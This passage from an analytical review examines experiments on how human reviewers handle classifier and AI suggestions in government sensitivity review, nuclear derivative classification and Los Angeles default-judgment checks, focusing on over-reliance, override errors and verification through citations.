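With imperfect predictions, the students made 41 errors and the classifier alone would have made 40. The students missed 17 sensitive documents and the classifier missed 16, and each wrongly flagged 24 that were not sensitive.

It is tempting to conclude that the students just copied the classifier, but these totals would look the same if they had overridden it constantly. Suppose they caught c of its 40 errors. To finish with 41 errors, they must also have turned c + 1 correct predictions into wrong decisions:

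40 − c + (c + 1) = 41.

So the students introduced one more error than they corrected, whatever the value of c, which McDonald and colleagues do not report. Later in their 2020 paper, they compare cases where students agreed and disagreed with the classifier, but they measure agreement against each student's own judgement and do not examine whether the expert would have sided with the student or the software.

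The individual scores set a minimum number of corrections. For example, two students found four of the five sensitive documents in the imperfect batch. The classifier had found only three, so each student must have corrected at least one of its misses. Adding up all such cases gives at least seven corrections out of 40, but the scores are also consistent with all 40. The miss rate could therefore have been anywhere from zero to 82.5%.

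Another of McDonald's results narrows this range. The students agreed with the imperfect classifier significantly less than with the perfect one, which they overrode 33 times. If they overrode the imperfect one at least as often, they caught at least 16 of its errors and introduced at least 17. This inference is rough, because his measure of agreement corrects for chance, but it makes blind copying unlikely. The students were probably checking the predictions and overriding them wrongly about as often as rightly.

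*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a more recent experiment, outside document review, that does separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. People answered 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. One form of AI assistance raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could have been chance. They adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they had only a limited ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones. If the Glasgow researchers broke down their logs in the same way, they could calculate the miss rate directly.

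The students' work may have had some value even if their checking did not make the document-level decisions more accurate. They also marked which passages were sensitive and said which exemption applied, and an agency needs both before it can redact anything. The classifier only labelled whole documents. But the researchers left analysis of the highlighted passages to future work, so nobody knows how good that part of the review was.

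### Overriding a classifier that was always right

The eight students given perfect predictions would have made no errors if they had accepted them all, but none did. Together they overrode the classifier 33 times in 160 judgements, and every override was a mistake by the study's standard. In 27 cases, a student flagged a document that the classifier had cleared, and in the other six, a student cleared a document that it had flagged. Each student made between one and nine mistakes.

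The software's errors fell from 40 in the imperfect batch to zero in the perfect one, but errors in the final decisions fell only from 41 to 33. Most of the benefit of better software was lost at the review stage. The automation paradox describes a different failure, in which people accept too much.

The students read slightly more slowly with perfect predictions than with imperfect ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance. McDonald suggests that they expected any classifier to make mistakes and spent extra time looking for them when there were none. He says testing this idea would take another study.

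Reviewers given perfect predictions overrode 21% of them. They would have made better decisions by accepting every prediction, but a manager who saw only the override rate might take it as a sign of conscientious review. An override rate is informative only alongside a count of how many overrides corrected an error and how many created one.

A fall in the override rate is no easier to interpret, because people can follow a system more without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time, the same rate as the imperfect classifier in Glasgow. Some participants also saw the system's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. This made them more likely to follow the advice when the two conclusions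 agreed, although agreement did not make the advice more likely to be correct. Seeing the two conclusions conflict did not help them catch errors.

Experienced officials can override badly too. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. According to the working-paper version, the other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, so banning overrides would also prevent the good ones.

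### Confidence scores and the cost of disagreeing

The researchers in the Glasgow study also simulated the confidence scores, assigning low, medium and high scores at random and then checking that they looked plausible for each document. Agreement between the students and the classifier nevertheless rose with the score. When the displayed confidence was high, six of the eight students reached a kappa above 0.5 with the classifier, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Only two did at low confidence, and only one at medium confidence.

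This suggests that a confidence score can persuade people even when it has little or no information behind it, but the evidence is fairly weak. The overall trend was statistically significant in 2020, but the differences between individual pairs of confidence levels were not. McDonald and colleagues also do not report how many of the classifier's mistakes carried each score, so the students may have had better reason to agree with it at some levels than at others.

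Disagreeing took longer than agreeing. The students' average speeds, in words per minute, were:

| Student's judgement | No prediction | Agreed with classifier | Disagreed with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 120 | 165 | 116 |
| Not sensitive | 224 | 288 | 188 |

Only the rise from 120 to 165 was statistically significant compared with having no prediction. Across all documents, though, the students worked about 95 words a minute faster when they agreed with the classifier than when they disagreed, a significant difference. This may be partly because people disagree more on difficult documents, which take longer anyway. Another explanation for the slow speed of 188 is that a student who has been told a document is sensitive and can't see why will probably read it again before clearing it.

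In an office that sets targets for pages reviewed, this makes agreeing with the prediction the easier way to meet them. The Glasgow students had no such targets, since the researchers paid them by the hour and encouraged them to take breaks.

One student, Reviewer 3, slowed down whenever the software made a prediction, whether or not the student agreed with it. After making ten errors without predictions, this student made the fewest errors with imperfect predictions (three) and with perfect ones (one). One person's results prove little, but we would expect this pattern if predictions help most when a reviewer treats them as a reason to look harder.

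### Experts disagree with each other

The "perfect" classifier was perfect only in that its predictions always matched one expert's judgement. A single expert judged each document in the study, as also happens in many departments, and a second expert would often have reached a different conclusion.

The evidence for this comes from *Towards a Classifier for Digital Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, Macdonald and colleagues, 2014). Seventeen assessors, twelve of them experienced government reviewers, judged 1,111 records for the same two exemptions. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.55 on 150 of the records judged by two assessors and 0.44 on another 50 judged by four.

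Suppose two reviewers each flag 16% of documents, the share that was sensitive in the larger collection behind the student experiment. At a kappa of 0.55, they disagree on about 12% of documents, and each flags only about 62% of the documents that the other flags. If a second expert had reviewed the students' perfect-prediction batch eight times without seeing any predictions, that expert would have disagreed with the answer key about 24 times in 160 judgements at a kappa of 0.55, or about 30 times at 0.44. The students, who saw the perfect predictions, disagreed with it 33 times.

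So some of the students' 33 "errors" may have been defensible readings of the exemptions, but probably not most of them. The students flagged 27 of the 120 documents that the first expert had cleared, even though each one was marked on screen as not sensitive. By the same calculation, a second expert would have flagged about 9 to 11.

A document's sensitivity can also change over time. *The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, 2019) gives the example of Brexit. Once the UK was negotiating its departure from the EU, old comments about other countries could become more sensitive. A reviewer who overrides a classifier trained on older decisions may be right about a document's current sensitivity, but a score based on those decisions would count the override as an error.

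### What this means for the weak and strong claims

The Glasgow results are evidence against the strong claim that final decisions get worse as the system improves. Total errors fell from 65 with no predictions to 41 with imperfect predictions and 33 with perfect ones. Larooij and Graus still cited the study in 2026 as evidence that classification makes reviewers faster and more accurate, and it is good evidence of that for reviewers like those in the experiment.

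The experiment was not a hard test of the claim, though. A better system is most likely to do harm when reviewers are already good without it, and these students had no measurable skill to lose. The perfect classifier also made no errors for them to miss, so they could only make things worse by overriding it. A much harder test would be to have someone with ten years' experience check a system that improves from 95% to 99% accuracy.

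The study cannot test the weak claim, which is that reviewers miss a larger share of a system's errors as the system improves. The share they missed is unknown for the imperfect classifier and undefined for the perfect one, which made no errors.

The conditions are also hard to compare because each used different documents. Every student saw the same 20 documents without predictions, another 20 with imperfect predictions and another 20 with perfect ones, and each batch contained just five sensitive documents. If the five in the unaided batch were unusually subtle, some of the apparent benefit of the predictions came from the choice of documents. Swapping the batches between conditions would have dealt with this. The increase from 13 sensitive documents found to 34 is probably too large for this to explain entirely, but its exact size is uncertain.

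McDonald and colleagues go further than their evidence when they suggest that governments could recruit less experienced, cheaper reviewers, support them with a classifier and keep the experts for high-risk documents. With the realistic classifier of the time, the students' decisions were no more accurate than the classifier's, and the students missed 17 of the 40 sensitive documents. Hiring such reviewers would put a person's name on each decision without making it more likely to be right. The proposal makes more sense if the novices' job is to locate the sensitive passages, or if a second reviewer checks every case where the novice and the classifier disagree.

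Experts might respond to predictions differently. They know more, so they should be better at spotting a wrong prediction, but they may also be more willing to reject a right one. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with members of the public on tutoring decisions. When the AI's suggestion was correct, the tutors were wrong more often than the public under three of the ways the researchers presented its advice. The two groups did not differ significantly when the AI explained its reasoning in text alone. The Sandia experiments tested government reviewers who were given wrong advice.

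The Glasgow experiment was also too short for students to develop the habits that come from months with software that is nearly always right. Each student saw 40 predictions over a few days, and in the imperfect batch one in four was wrong. Testing for those habits would take much longer. The imperfect classifier made 40 errors in 160 judgements, but a classifier that is wrong 1% of the time would need 4,000 judgements to make as many. At the speeds the students reached with perfect predictions, those judgements would take nearly 140 hours of reading 500-word documents, mostly to confirm correct predictions.

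## The Sandia experiments: expert reviewers given wrong suggestions

The Glasgow reviewers were students who had almost no skill at the task without help, so bad advice could do little to worsen their performance. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) reports two similar experiments with technical experts at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The experts decided whether documents contained classified information, sometimes with a correct suggestion from software, sometimes with a wrong one and sometimes with none.

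### What a derivative classifier does

The experts were derivative classifiers, who are people, although "classifier" usually means software in this field. Someone with higher authority decides what should be secret and approves a classification guide, which states whether specific facts, about a weapon system for example, are classified and at what level. The derivative classifier compares a document with the guide and decides whether it contains classified facts.

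The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) allows reviewers of nuclear weapons information to judge only material in their own area of expertise, and requires them to base each decision on a guide or another approved source. If they can't find guidance that applies, the question goes to the Department of Energy. Documents intended for public release also need a review by the department's Office of Classification or an official with delegated authority, so one expert's mistake does not necessarily make a secret public.

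The rules are more explicit than those for government deliberations, but applying them still takes judgement. Two unclassified facts can become classified when combined in a particular way, so an expert can't just look up terms one at a time.

Stites and her co-authors worried that the prevalence effect would cause experts to miss the rare errors of good software. A single classified document that both the software and the expert miss could do grave damage.

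### Experiment 1: short excerpts

Fourteen experts each judged 24 excerpts of about ten lines, all about the same weapon system. Sixteen were classified. Each expert saw 12 excerpts with a correct suggestion, six with a wrong one and six with none. The researchers rotated the excerpts between conditions, which the Glasgow study had not done, so differences in difficulty are less likely to explain the results.

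They measured how well the experts distinguished classified from unclassified excerpts with a statistic called d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of classified excerpts the expert flags, F is the share of unclassified excerpts the expert flags, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. An expert who guesses at random would be expected to score a d′ of 0, and one who flags 80% of the classified excerpts and 20% of the others scores about 1.7. Correct suggestions raised d′ above its unaided level and wrong suggestions lowered it, and both differences were statistically significant.

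The experts' accuracy fell most, by 25% from baseline, when a machine-learning model labelled a classified excerpt "Unclassified" and displayed the terms it had picked out. For security reasons, the paper gives only percentage changes. If the experts had found 80% of classified excerpts unaided, this drop would take them to 60% and double their misses. If they had found 60%, it would take them to 45%.

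Labelling an unclassified excerpt as classified did not significantly reduce accuracy, but the experts took longer to clear these excerpts, probably because they were looking closely for classified information that was not there.

### Did the displayed terms cause the drop?

The experiment used two kinds of software. One was a machine-learning model that had learned which terms distinguish classified documents from unclassified ones. It displayed a score and a list of terms, which it also highlighted in the text. The other was a rule-based system that compared the text with rules from the classification guide and normally displayed the rules that applied. But when it wrongly suggested "Unclassified", it displayed no rules or highlighting, and the experts' accuracy did not fall significantly.

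Stites and colleagues concluded that experts were more likely to go along with a wrong suggestion when the software gave them more information. That may be true, but the experiment changed both the type of software and the amount of information, so it cannot separate their effects. A cleaner test would show the same model's wrong label with and without the terms. The paper also compares each kind of wrong suggestion with the baseline but reports no direct comparison between them. Even if only one kind caused a significant drop from the baseline, that would not show a reliable difference between the two.

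The 25% figure also rests on few judgements. If the researchers divided the wrong suggestions evenly between the two systems, each expert saw two classified excerpts with this kind of wrong suggestion, making 28 judgements in all. The reported test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.017. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but it would not be significant after a standard correction for comparing six kinds of suggestion with the baseline. The paper mentions no correction.

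The researchers created wrong suggestions by changing the label but not the displayed terms, so the terms did not support the wrong label. A classified excerpt marked "Unclassified" displayed the same terms that would have accompanied a "Classified" label. The experts had this evidence against the suggestion in front of them and still accepted the suggestion more often. Perhaps the highlighting made it look as if the software had evaluated those terms and rated them harmless.

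An earlier Sandia experiment avoids the confusion between software types. In *Sage Advice?*, Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues (2021) asked 200 people recruited online to identify spam emails with help from a single model, which displayed zero, three or seven of the features behind its prediction. People were more likely to accept the model's failure to flag a spam email if they saw more features, especially if the model was right 88% of the time rather than 50%. However, the participants were not experts, and those with the more accurate model saw only five missed spam emails each.

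The form of the explanation may matter too. In *AI Knows Best?*, the study of tutoring decisions, experienced tutors made the wrong decision on 66% of items when the AI's label was wrong and had no explanation. The rate was 65% when the relevant words were highlighted and 75% when the label came with a written reason. Tutors who saw no label got 52% of these items wrong, so over-reliance explains only part of the errors. Across tutors and members of the public, written reasons had a significant effect and highlighting did not, which is some evidence that highlighting did not cause the drop at Sandia. Neither kind of explanation made people significantly more accurate, and both made them slower.

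Information that leaves the conclusion to the reviewer seems safer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested ten forms of AI assistance on people checking factual claims. Displaying the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence led to over-reliance. Displaying only search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, although this benefit disappeared as the checkers gained practice. At Sandia, the equivalent would be to display the relevant passage and the rule from the guide without a suggested classification. (Legal citations, which the Los Angeles court experiment tested, are another kind of explanation, because the reader can look them up.)

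### Experiment 2: whole documents

The second experiment was closer to the real job. Seven experts read complete documents, 1 to 113 pages long, with an interactive classification guide beside the text. Only the rule-based system made suggestions. It ticked the rules it had matched, and the experts could click through to the text that had triggered each one. They could also tick or untick rules and see how the suggested classification changed. The researchers prepared 16 documents, 12 of them classified, and each expert reviewed 5 to 14.

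To count as correct, an expert had to choose exactly the right level and category of classification. The results for classified documents, compared with having no suggestion, were:

| Suggestion | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +100% | +43% to +157% | −42% |
| Wrong | +14% | −85% to +113% | −10% |

The times cover only documents that the experts judged correctly. A doubling of average accuracy implies that unaided experts were right at most half the time. The scoring was strict, however, and an expert who recognised a document as classified but chose the wrong level was marked wrong. Stites and colleagues caution that the task does not represent normal work, where an unsure expert can consult a colleague.

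The researchers ran no significance tests because they had few participants. They calculated the intervals with a formula meant for larger samples. The usual adjustment for seven people widens the interval for correct suggestions to roughly +29% to +171%, which stays above zero, so the benefit still looks real.

We can conclude very little from the result for wrong suggestions, because the interval includes both an almost total loss of accuracy and a doubling of it. The interactive guide may have helped experts avoid being misled by the software's errors, as the researchers suggest, but each expert saw at most two wrong suggestions, so the experiment produced no more than 14 judgements on them.

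### Misplaced confidence

The experts rated their confidence in each decision from 0 to 100. On classified documents, they were generally more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. But when they accepted a wrong "Unclassified" suggestion, they were more confident than when they correctly rejected the software's advice.

This finding rests on the same 14 judgements or fewer, so it needs to be replicated, but it has a plausible explanation. Suppose an expert and a piece of software each judge 80% of documents correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree on a yes-or-no question, they are right about 94% of the time (0.64 / 0.68), so the expert should feel more confident. If the expert has just followed the software, the agreement may feel equally reassuring, but the decision is right only 80% of the time. Rejecting the software's advice makes the expert less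 confident, because the expert knows the two disagree.

An office that cannot check every decision twice might recheck only those its reviewers felt least sure about. This would catch some mistakes on difficult documents but could miss those caused by the software. Suppose the office rechecks every decision with a confidence rating below 70. An expert who correctly overrides the software with a confidence of 60 gets a second reviewer, but one who follows the software and wrongly clears a classified document with a confidence of 85 does not.

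Showing reviewers how confident the software is can make their own confidence a less reliable sign of whether they are right. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence an AI displayed. Most participants were already overconfident, but the AI was more overconfident still, so the shift made their confidence a worse guide to their accuracy.

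The software's confidence may be a better way to select items for human review if someone has tested it against known answers. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking model 50 times on each item and measured how often it gave the same verdict. They sent the 280 least certain of the 1,918 items to people working without AI help. On those items, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people's majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for those items raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

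Even so, this check did not cover most of the AI's errors. Of its roughly 236 errors, about 111 were among the 280 uncertain items. The other 125 or so were on items where the AI was confident, which no person would have reviewed.

### Testing the effect of rarity

The two Sandia document experiments did not vary the error rate, so they cannot show whether experts miss more errors as errors become rarer. Errors were not rare in either experiment. A third of the suggestions in the first were wrong, as were a third of those on classified documents in the second. Yet the paper's conclusion attributes the misplaced confidence to a setting where "model errors were rare".

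Later research on derivative classification has focused on the software. In 2025, Gelbard and Hamilton trained models on declassified documents for *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*. The best model found just over 70% of the Top Secret documents, but they did not test how reviewers would respond to its suggestions.

The Sandia group later varied accuracy, but with letter shapes instead of documents. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online to look for a perfect T among similar shapes. Simulated software drew a box around any T it detected. It could box the wrong shape or leave a T unmarked, much as redaction software can suggest a needless redaction or miss a sensitive passage.

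In the first experiment with this software, its accuracy ranged from 50% to 95%. People's final accuracy rose with it, from 87% to 97%. A separate group working without the software reached 80%. But people failed to reject a wrongly placed box significantly more often with the 95% system than with the 50% system, even though checking a box took only a glance. These missed errors support the weak claim, but the rise in final accuracy contradicts the strong one.

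A follow-up experiment varied the mix of errors. The table shows two of the mixes, with 120 images per person. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Main type of error | Software accuracy | Errors of that type | Share caught | Errors left per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked T | 70% | 24 | 46% | 13 |
| Unmarked T | 90% | 8 | 26% | 6 |
| Wrong box | 70% | 24 | 58% | 10 |
| Wrong box | 90% | 8 | 89% | 1 |

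With the better software, people caught a smaller share of the errors when most were unmarked Ts, and a larger share when most were wrong boxes. Both changes were statistically significant. In the spam experiment, people were also more likely to notice a false alarm from the more accurate model. So the weak claim does not hold for every kind of error. The better software left fewer errors in both halves of the table.

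If records officers behaved the same way, improving redaction software could make them better at spotting needless redactions but worse at finding the passages it missed. But the participants earned $2 for a short online task with nothing at stake, and Matzen and colleagues expect motivated professionals to behave differently. The better software in the study also made so few errors that each person's catch rate depended on a handful of images.

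Participants' performance also varied with their beliefs about the software. Among those using the 50% system, participants who overestimated its accuracy answered 67% of the images with software errors correctly, compared with 85% for those who judged its accuracy accurately. Over-trust may have made them search less carefully, as the theoretical models predict, but they may also have overestimated the software because they missed its mistakes.

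## Default judgments in Los Angeles: AI advice with citations

A citation shows a reviewer where to check whether a recommendation is right, which the highlighted terms at Sandia did not. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built on this idea, the Default Assistant, for the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States. In a randomised trial, law students who used the tool were faster and more accurate than those who worked without it. The researchers believe this may be the first study of people using AI for a legal task to find substantial gains in both speed and accuracy.

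### Judgments against people who do not respond

If a person who is sued does not respond, the court can issue a default judgment, a ruling for the other side without a trial. This can lead to deductions from the person's wages. Defendants respond in only 6% of the debt collection cases filed at the Los Angeles court. Many of the plaintiffs are debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from lenders or other debt buyers. Errors in amounts, dates and addresses can arise as a debt changes hands, and if the defendant does not respond, nobody on the other side points them out.

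California law therefore makes the court check. Since 2014, a debt buyer has had to state certain facts in its complaint (the document that starts the lawsuit) and support them with business records and a sworn declaration. If it has not complied, the court "shall not enter a default judgment", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. With help from the court's judges and attorneys, the Stanford team divided the review into seven requirements:

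- **Consistency of request and complaint:** the debt buyer does not ask for more in its request for default judgment than it did in the complaint.
- **Agreement to the debt:** the complaint includes a contract, or a monthly statement showing that the defendant used the account.
- **Sworn declaration:** someone with personal knowledge of the records has signed a declaration under penalty of perjury.
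- **Charge-off balance:** the complaint gives the balance at the time the original lender wrote off the debt, and the evidence supports it.
- **Last payment date and time limit:** the evidence supports the stated date of the last payment, and the debt buyer sued within four years of it.
- **Debtor's address:** the complaint gives the last address the lender had, and the evidence supports it.
- **Chain of title:** the complaint names every company that bought the debt after the write-off, and the evidence supports the sequence.

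The court sends as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year to its research attorneys. The researchers estimate that the attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, and an average file has 55 pages. Stanford's Rhode Center, which is running the project with the court, says that having staff check these requests at all makes the court a national leader.

To test the existing check, the team audited 188 cases that had ended in default judgment. Three law students independently reviewed each file, taking 14 minutes on average, and the team treated the majority view as correct. About 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the debt buyer should have had to correct first. Roughly half the cases came from a random sample of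 requests. The court rejected none of these 92 requests on these grounds, although six had defects that should have barred judgment.

Six cases are too few for a precise miss rate, but the problem was not new. In the Judicial Council of California's *Civil Practice and Procedure* (2017), a committee proposed a special form for these requests because courts across the state had entered many default judgments without meeting the legal requirements. The strong claim is therefore unlikely to hold in Los Angeles, since there was little effective oversight to lose.

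### How the assistant reaches a recommendation

The software converts the scanned files into text, keeping the layout of tables, and splits the text into pages. It stores each page with a list of numbers representing its meaning, so a search can find relevant pages even when they use different words from the query. Each legal requirement consists of several narrower questions. For each question, the assistant retrieves the four or ten most relevant pages, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 language model picks out the quotes and tables needed to answer it.

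A separate program then searches the original file for each quote. If it finds the quote, it substitutes the exact wording from the file; otherwise, it discards the quote. The language model then receives the remaining quotes, decides whether the requirement is "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", and writes a short explanation with citations. The team chose this order because earlier research had found that models make fewer unsupported claims when they select their evidence before writing.

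The matching step ensures that the quoted words are in the file, but it can't ensure that they support the conclusion or that the search didn't miss a page that contradicts them.

In the paper's example, the first question about the date of last payment is whether the complaint gives one. The screen shows "Satisfied", an explanation that the last payment was on 4 December 2022, and the supporting sentence from page 2 of the complaint. The reviewer can click once to open that page with the sentence highlighted, and then makes the decision. This takes seconds, but it only establishes what the debt buyer has alleged. The reviewer still has to check whether the business records show the same payment, and then count four years from the last payment. If the records match the complaint, the debt buyer had until early December 2026 to sue. If they instead show that the last payment was in January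 2019, a lawsuit filed in March 2023 came about two months too late, even if the assistant quoted the complaint accurately.

A recommendation of "Not Satisfied" can be harder to check. When the assistant has found no record of the payment, there is no quote to open, and the reviewer has to search the file to be sure that the record is missing. (The study's test is also narrower than the law. The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, accepts either the date of default or the date of last payment, so a complaint giving only the former could comply with the statute on this point and still fail the study's test.)

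### What the trial found

The team recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training, designed with a court attorney who specialises in these reviews. It then assigned them at random to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 real cases, with up to 10 minutes for each. Both groups had the same files and the same checklist of requirements. The analysis compares 204 reviews from each group. (Sixty-six students reviewing 12 cases each would produce 792 reviews, and the paper does not explain why it analyses only 408.)

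Students with the assistant judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. They also worked 25.9% faster. On average, they took about 4 minutes 16 seconds to assess all seven requirements in a case, compared with 5 minutes 46 seconds without the assistant. Both differences were highly statistically significant. The students' confidence rose by only 2.2 points out of 100, which could have been due to chance.

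A summary of Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) gives different figures, with errors falling by 53% and time by 33%. These match the best results for single requirements in an earlier version of the study, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*. In the later version, errors across all seven requirements fell by about 46%.

The table shows accuracy for each requirement and the number of defects each group found. The defect counts are calculated from the reported rates.

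| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Defects | Found without assistant | Found with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 32 | 29 | 31 |
| Charge-off balance | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Debtor's address | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Chain of title | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
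| Agreement to the debt | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0 | – | – |
| Sworn declaration | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0 | – | – |
| Consistency of request and complaint | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 18 | 11 | 17 |

The accuracy gains over unaided students were statistically significant for the first three requirements. On six of the seven, students with the assistant also did slightly better than the assistant would have done alone, although Worledge and colleagues did not find this advantage statistically significant.

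The exception was the requirement that the request be consistent with the complaint, where the assisted students scored 0.91 and the assistant 0.93. The assisted students found 17 of the 18 defects, six more than the unaided students, but rejected about 18 sound items, compared with 13 for the unaided students. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have made about 14 errors on this requirement instead of 19.

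The debtor's address had the opposite pattern. Accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.92, but the students found one fewer defect, so recall fell from 0.68 to 0.63. A difference of one case means little by itself, but it shows that accuracy can rise while reviewers find fewer defects. Accuracy rose here because most items were sound and the students rejected fewer of those.

Across the whole trial, the reported rates imply that the unaided students made 167 errors on the 1,428 requirements they judged, and the assisted students made 91. Of the 76 errors avoided, 68 were needless rejections and only eight were missed defects. Avoiding needless rejections saves the court and the debt buyer work, but only catching more defects protects people from judgments they should not face. For the most serious defects, which should bar judgment altogether, the unaided students rejected 8 of 11 cases and the assisted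 students 9 of 11.

### What students did with wrong recommendations

To measure over-reliance, the researchers compared the two groups' decisions on every requirement the assistant got wrong. They counted a case as over-reliance if the assisted student accepted the wrong recommendation and an unaided student had judged the same requirement correctly. The assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but the unaided students tended to get slightly more of these requirements right, so the wrong advice probably misled some people. The researchers counted a case as useful reliance if the assisted student followed a correct recommendation and an unaided student had judged the same requirement incorrectly. Useful reliance outweighed over-reliance.

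A weakness of the method is that it compares different people. A student who accepted a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without it, and the unaided student might have been better at the task. The overall difference between the groups is more informative than any single pair of students, and it was small.

We can also estimate how often the students overruled the assistant when it was right. Its reported accuracy implies 106 errors in 1,428 recommendations, or 7.4%. If the students caught c of these errors and added a new ones, then

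106 − c + a = 91,

so they corrected 15 more errors than they introduced. That is better than in the Glasgow experiment, where the students introduced one more error than they corrected. But if they caught more than half of the assistant's errors overall, meaning at least 54, they must also have turned at least 39 correct recommendations into wrong decisions.

### When checking is quicker than finding

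Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for tasks where a person can verify an answer faster than they could produce it. The last payment date is a good example. A reviewer may have to read dozens of pages to find it but only one line to confirm it, so even a hurried reviewer has time to check.

The time savings roughly follow this pattern. Students saved 30% to 34% of their time on the last payment date, the charge-off balance, the debtor's address and the sworn declaration, all of which require searching many pages for specific facts. They saved 18% on the chain of title, where they also had to work out whether each sale followed from the one before, and 7% on the agreement to the debt, which they could find in one place. Neither smaller saving was statistically significant.

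*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever explanation the system gives. On that view, the Los Angeles result should carry over to other fact-finding work, such as checking rent ledgers in eviction cases, but much less to judging whether a memo is deliberative. Citations also shouldn't help a records officer much with a page that redaction software has left unmarked, since there is nothing to cite.

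The trial had no group that saw recommendations without citations, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the citations. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of support. Participants checked facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science news articles, and about 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation written by a language model. People given the paragraphs were faster than those given the full article and about as accurate. People given the explanations were also faster, but they caught fewer errors. For complex answers, the full article may still be the safer choice. The Default Assistant shows both a quote and a written explanation, and a reviewer who reads only the explanation may lose the benefit of the quote.

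Pointing to the text also worked better than summarising it in an earlier legal experiment. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), 206 law students read three legal complaints and answered detailed questions about them. Some saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw the complaint with words shaded according to their influence on that summary, and others saw both or neither. Shading alone cut the average time from 1,338 to 941 seconds (30%), with no loss of accuracy. The summary alone brought no gain, and adding it to the shading seemed to reduce the time saved.

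That experiment shows that AI can save time, but it did not test oversight. Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints whose AI summaries two attorneys had judged good enough to publish, so the students had no bad summaries to catch. It is also unclear why the AI saved time. Students with shading were no more likely to answer a question correctly when the shading covered the answer, so the shading may have helped in some way other than showing them where to look.

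Citations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI answer with sources and let them change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

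The numbers are small, and physicians who were already inclined to accept an answer may have judged its sources more generously. But this experiment measured over-reliance more directly than the Los Angeles trial, because it recorded each person's own answer before showing the advice. Differences between the tasks could also explain the results. A quoted payment date nearly settles what the complaint alleges, while a medical textbook passage must be applied to a particular patient and can lead to the wrong diagnosis even when it is accurate and relevant. Even in the debt cases, a quote from the complaint could mislead a reviewer who treats it as proof of the payment.

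### Conditions in the court and in the trial

The court rejected none of the six requests with barring defects in its sample, while the unaided students rejected 8 of 11 such requests and students with the assistant rejected one more. The students had more time and a checklist, which is not part of the court's standard procedure. At 30,000 requests a year, giving staff the 5 minutes 46 seconds that unaided students took, instead of the present four minutes, would require about 880 more hours, or roughly half a full-time job. This extra time might achieve much of the improvement without AI, though the unaided students also rejected many sound requests, which would create more work. The assistant could also help more under the court's real time pressure than it did in the trial, since staff with four minutes have less chance of finding the evidence themselves.

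The time limit may have affected the results in another way. When a student ran out of time, the website recorded every unfinished requirement as satisfied. That was usually correct, because only 89 of the 1,428 requirements were defective, but any defect among the unfinished requirements counted as missed. The unaided students were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often, and this rule may explain some of the assistant's small advantage in finding defects. The paper does not report how many requirements the website recorded this way.

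Before the majority vote, the law students who prepared the answer key agreed with each other on the last payment date in 88% of cases and on the consistency of the request in 90%. Some apparent errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements.

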